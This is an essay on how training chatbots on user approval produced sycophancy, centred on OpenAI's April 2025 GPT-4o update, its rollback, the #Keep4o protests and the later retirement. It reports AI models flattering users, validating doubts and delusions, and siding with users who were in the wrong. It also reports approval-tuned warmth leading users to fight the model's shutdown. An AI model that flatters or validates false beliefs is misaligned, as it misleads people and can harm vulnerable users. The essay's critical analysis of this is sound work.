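A developer first trains a language model on a huge amount of text and then adjusts how it answers. In this second stage, the model writes answers to sample questions, software scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company combines several scores, called reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The weights on these signals shape the finished model much as ranking weights shape a feed, but to change them for a live chatbot, the developer has to train a new version or go back to an old one rather than edit a number.

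According to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), the scores for what people like usually come from a second model trained to predict which of two answers paid workers will choose. Tuning a chatbot on these scores can lead it to pursue human approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a user's false claim, which the paper calls "sycophancy".

A company can also learn from its customers. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta trained a model to predict when a user of the Meta AI chatbot would put a heart on a reply, which happened to about one message in 1,000. They chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to be active in their second week. Then they trained three versions of the chatbot with the same weights for helpfulness and safety but different weights for hearts, and tested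 them on real users:

| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

People often put a heart on a friendly goodbye, so the version that weighted hearts most heavily learned to say goodbye too often, sometimes in every reply. Both versions trained on hearts were more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The 28% rise amounts to 280 extra hearts per million messages, but the tone changed for everyone assigned that version, including people who never used hearts. The model that predicted hearts also sometimes gave justified refusals lower scores, because people rarely reward a chatbot for refusing.

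Even a slight preference for flattery among raters can have a large effect. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, another study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three public collections of human choices between answers. When one answer agreed with the user more than the other, people preferred it about 59% of the time in two collections and 52% in the third. They were often right to prefer it, because the user's claim was correct.

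*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method described above, magnifies such a preference. Training balances a higher reward against staying close to the original model, and a number β sets how strongly the reward counts. In the standard formulation, a 59 to 41 preference multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by (59 ÷ 41)^β. If the original model flatters people in 30% of its answers, the share rises to 38% with β at 1 and to 73% with β at 5, although the raters' preference is the same in both cases.

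### How approval enters release decisions

Han and colleagues also used their heart predictions to judge finished models. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the predictions correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts during live tests, so Meta could reject a version that users would like less before anyone used it. The researchers warned against relying on this score alone because it mainly measures positive tone.

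OpenAI runs A/B tests comparing thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers, and patterns of use. It began tracking how often people used ChatGPT in early 2023, which was controversial inside a company that had mostly focused on research. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that by April 2025 the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success. The New York Times investigation was based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

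### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

That month OpenAI was choosing among several candidates for an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. One, known internally as HH, did best in the A/B tests. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to return daily.

OpenAI also asks experienced staff to talk with each new model, a step it calls a "vibe check". The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said HH seemed off because it was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI says that some testers felt the behaviour was "slightly off" but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests. The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was, but in both the company received one and launched HH because users had liked it.

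The A/B test was badly suited to catching this fault. OpenAI had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to HH's training, then judged the result partly by the same kind of rating. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well in both training and testing. OpenAI's launch checks included no test for sycophancy, although its rival Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI's safety tests could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide.

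OpenAI completed the launch on Friday 25 April. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot answered that the idea "has potential". OpenAI also acknowledged more serious effects, saying the model was validating people's doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive decisions.

Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. Fortune (2025) reports a hacker's claim that the old prompt included the line "Try to match the user's vibe". On Monday, OpenAI began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

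OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. On 2 May it added that the update had combined the new reward with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but in OpenAI's early assessment, together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI published no tests of the separate changes, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings. But employees also told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

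### The version that OpenAI restored

The rollback took ChatGPT back to GG, a version from late March. OpenAI described GG as more balanced, but Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. GG was better at mathematics, science and coding than its predecessors, and OpenAI didn't want to lose those gains by going back further. A rollback restores an old version's faults along with its strengths. GG remained the default until August.

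Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The cases do not show how many of these crises would have happened anyway, but some of the conversations are hard to defend. In one, ChatGPT told an accountant that he was living in a computer simulation.

OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had already surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Lonely people may use it more, so this doesn't prove that ChatGPT harmed them, but it does make how often people return a poor measure of whether a chatbot is good for them.

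### Users demand GPT-4o back

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and challenged delusional ideas more often. The developer Simon Willison (2025) noted that there was no transition period, and accounts lost the older models once they received GPT-5.

Protests began within hours under the hashtag #Keep4o, and some subscribers cancelled (Ticong, 2025, *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*). Within days OpenAI restored the model for paying customers. Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal, VentureBeat reported. He wrote that people seemed more attached to particular models than to earlier technology, and that suddenly removing models people relied on for work had been a mistake (Platformer, *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*).

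In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English posts that used the hashtag on X over nine days. About 27% expressed a personal attachment to GPT-4o, and 13% described depending on it for work. Many people also objected to losing the choice of model. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are weak evidence about the hundreds of millions of people who used ChatGPT. But a small group can influence a company if its members are paying customers who complain in public.

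These users objected for different reasons. Some had built working routines around GPT-4o and had good reason to object when it disappeared overnight. Many others missed its warmth, which is hard for a user to tell apart from flattery.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned for emotional warmth can lead its users to oppose its retirement. The result resembles the shutdown problem that Soares and colleagues described, but here the resistance came from users. OpenAI could switch GPT-4o off at any time, and nothing suggests that the model was trying to prevent this. Training on approval had favoured answers that people grew fond of, and those people then campaigned to keep the model, which made it less corrigible in practice.

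### The retirement of February 2026

OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Users got fifteen days' notice, which was hardly "plenty" but more than the previous August, when they got none. They protested again (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), but this time OpenAI went ahead with the retirement.

By then only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users chose GPT-4o on a given day. The share was higher among those who could choose it, because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying customers. If one user in 20 had access, for instance, their share would be 2%. Still, the company had much less to lose than in August.

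OpenAI had also given the protesters part of what they wanted. It said their feedback had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let people choose a friendly style and adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm. These options probably made the retirement easier. They may also have brought back some of the behaviour that GPT-5 had reduced, if a friendlier ChatGPT is less likely to tell people when they are wrong.

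Outsiders can no longer use GPT-4o's later versions for comparison. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), OpenAI withdrew the continually updated version from its service for developers on 17 February. The latest fixed version still available dated from November 2024, months before the flattering updates.

### New release rules and measures of reliance

After the April failure, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's personality, honesty or reliability as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to its expert testers, sometimes let volunteers try a model first, and announce even subtle updates. These rules address the mistake directly, but they matter most when users love a version that testers distrust, and outsiders would not normally hear about such a dispute.

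OpenAI also changed how it describes success. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), it said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people left having done what they came for. It said it still pays attention to whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, because a return shows that ChatGPT is useful. Returns can show usefulness, but HH had also raised daily returns.

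OpenAI now also looks for signs of distress and dependence. ChatGPT suggests breaks during long sessions, OpenAI searches conversations for discussion of suicide and self-harm, and parents can receive alerts. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI examined a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania (560,000 of its 800 million weekly users) and 0.15% showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT (1.2 million). The company could use such figures as guardrail metrics when it reviews a new version.

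Independent tests suggest that GPT-5 was safer than GPT-4o. Psychiatrists at Stanford University, working with the nonprofit Common Sense Media, found GPT-5 better at recognising mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. The MIT laboratory also found that it did significantly better in simulated crises, but said it still responded poorly to feelings of addiction to chatbots.

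### Pressure to use the ratings again

In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". According to employees who saw his message, he wrote that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal to increase daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

Altman declared a "code red" in early December. In a memo, he told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", which include one-click ratings, as Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) report in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*. Internal dashboards had shown that using these signals significantly raised daily use, and Altman believed the company had dealt with their worst effects. Tangermann reports in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats* that Altman also wanted OpenAI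 at the top of LM Arena, a leaderboard on which users vote for the better of two answers.

The memo came just over seven months after the rollback. The blogger ziyunli, who quotes further passages from the report by Schechner and colleagues, adds that some staff had warned early on that overusing the signals could make a model unsafe. Versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on the signals had improved little in science or reasoning, but engineers kept using them because users liked the results.

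The incentive that weakened corrections at Facebook was also present at OpenAI, where a safer product became a problem because people used it less than the company wanted. None of this proves that OpenAI made ChatGPT more flattering again. A company can learn a lot from ratings, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and OpenAI's new tests may catch the side effects.

### Has flattery fallen?

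The evidence from 2026 does not settle this. In March, *Science* published a study by Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues at Stanford, which Lee (2026) summarises in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, a Korean article on AI flattery. The researchers gave 11 models from several companies real requests for personal advice. Human respondents had approved of the user's behaviour 39% of the time, and the models approved 49 percentage points more often. In about 2,000 cases where most Reddit commenters had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models still sided with the writer 51% of the time.

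The researchers also ran experiments with 2,405 people. After one conversation with a flattering chatbot, participants were more convinced they were right and less willing to apologise. They trusted that chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. This is the strongest evidence that a company that selects models by approval and return visits will tend to select flattering ones. However, a stated wish to come back is weaker evidence than months of actual use.

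Personalisation may add to the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with 3,298 messages written to invite unjustified agreement. Placing a profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate of such agreement by about seven percentage points. The profiles were synthetic and each test covered a single reply, so the effect in real use could be larger or smaller. A company that gives its chatbot a memory to keep customers loyal should test for unjustified agreement with the memory switched on.

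These studies show that flattery was still common, but neither followed one company's models over time, so they don't show whether it was declining. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reports that some users think ChatGPT is as sycophantic as ever, but the reporter's own five tests didn't match that impression. To show whether sycophancy is declining, OpenAI would have to run the same test on every version and publish the scores.

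### Where chatbots differ from feeds

OpenAI replaced HH in about a day, as fast as any operator could withdraw a ranking change. As with a feed, the rollback did not remove the causes of the fault. OpenAI kept collecting approval ratings and soon set a new target for daily use.

A feed, however, earns more when someone scrolls for longer because it shows them more advertisements, while a chatbot subscriber pays the same price no matter how many answers the company has to pay to compute. If a subscription is $20 a month and each answer costs one cent, a subscriber who asks for 300 answers leaves the company $17, and one who asks for 1,500 leaves it $5. Advisor Perspectives (2026) described ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users as an enormous computing cost.

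OpenAI has argued that subscriptions align its interests with its users', since people will pay for a chatbot that helps them. That is an advantage over a feed, but people also keep paying for a companion they can't bear to lose, as the GPT-4o protests showed. In February 2026, days before retiring GPT-4o, OpenAI introduced advertisements on ChatGPT's free and Go plans, according to ChatAI's *OpenAI Pulls GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and More in Major ChatGPT Model Shift* (2026). Longer conversations on those plans can now bring in revenue as well as add costs.
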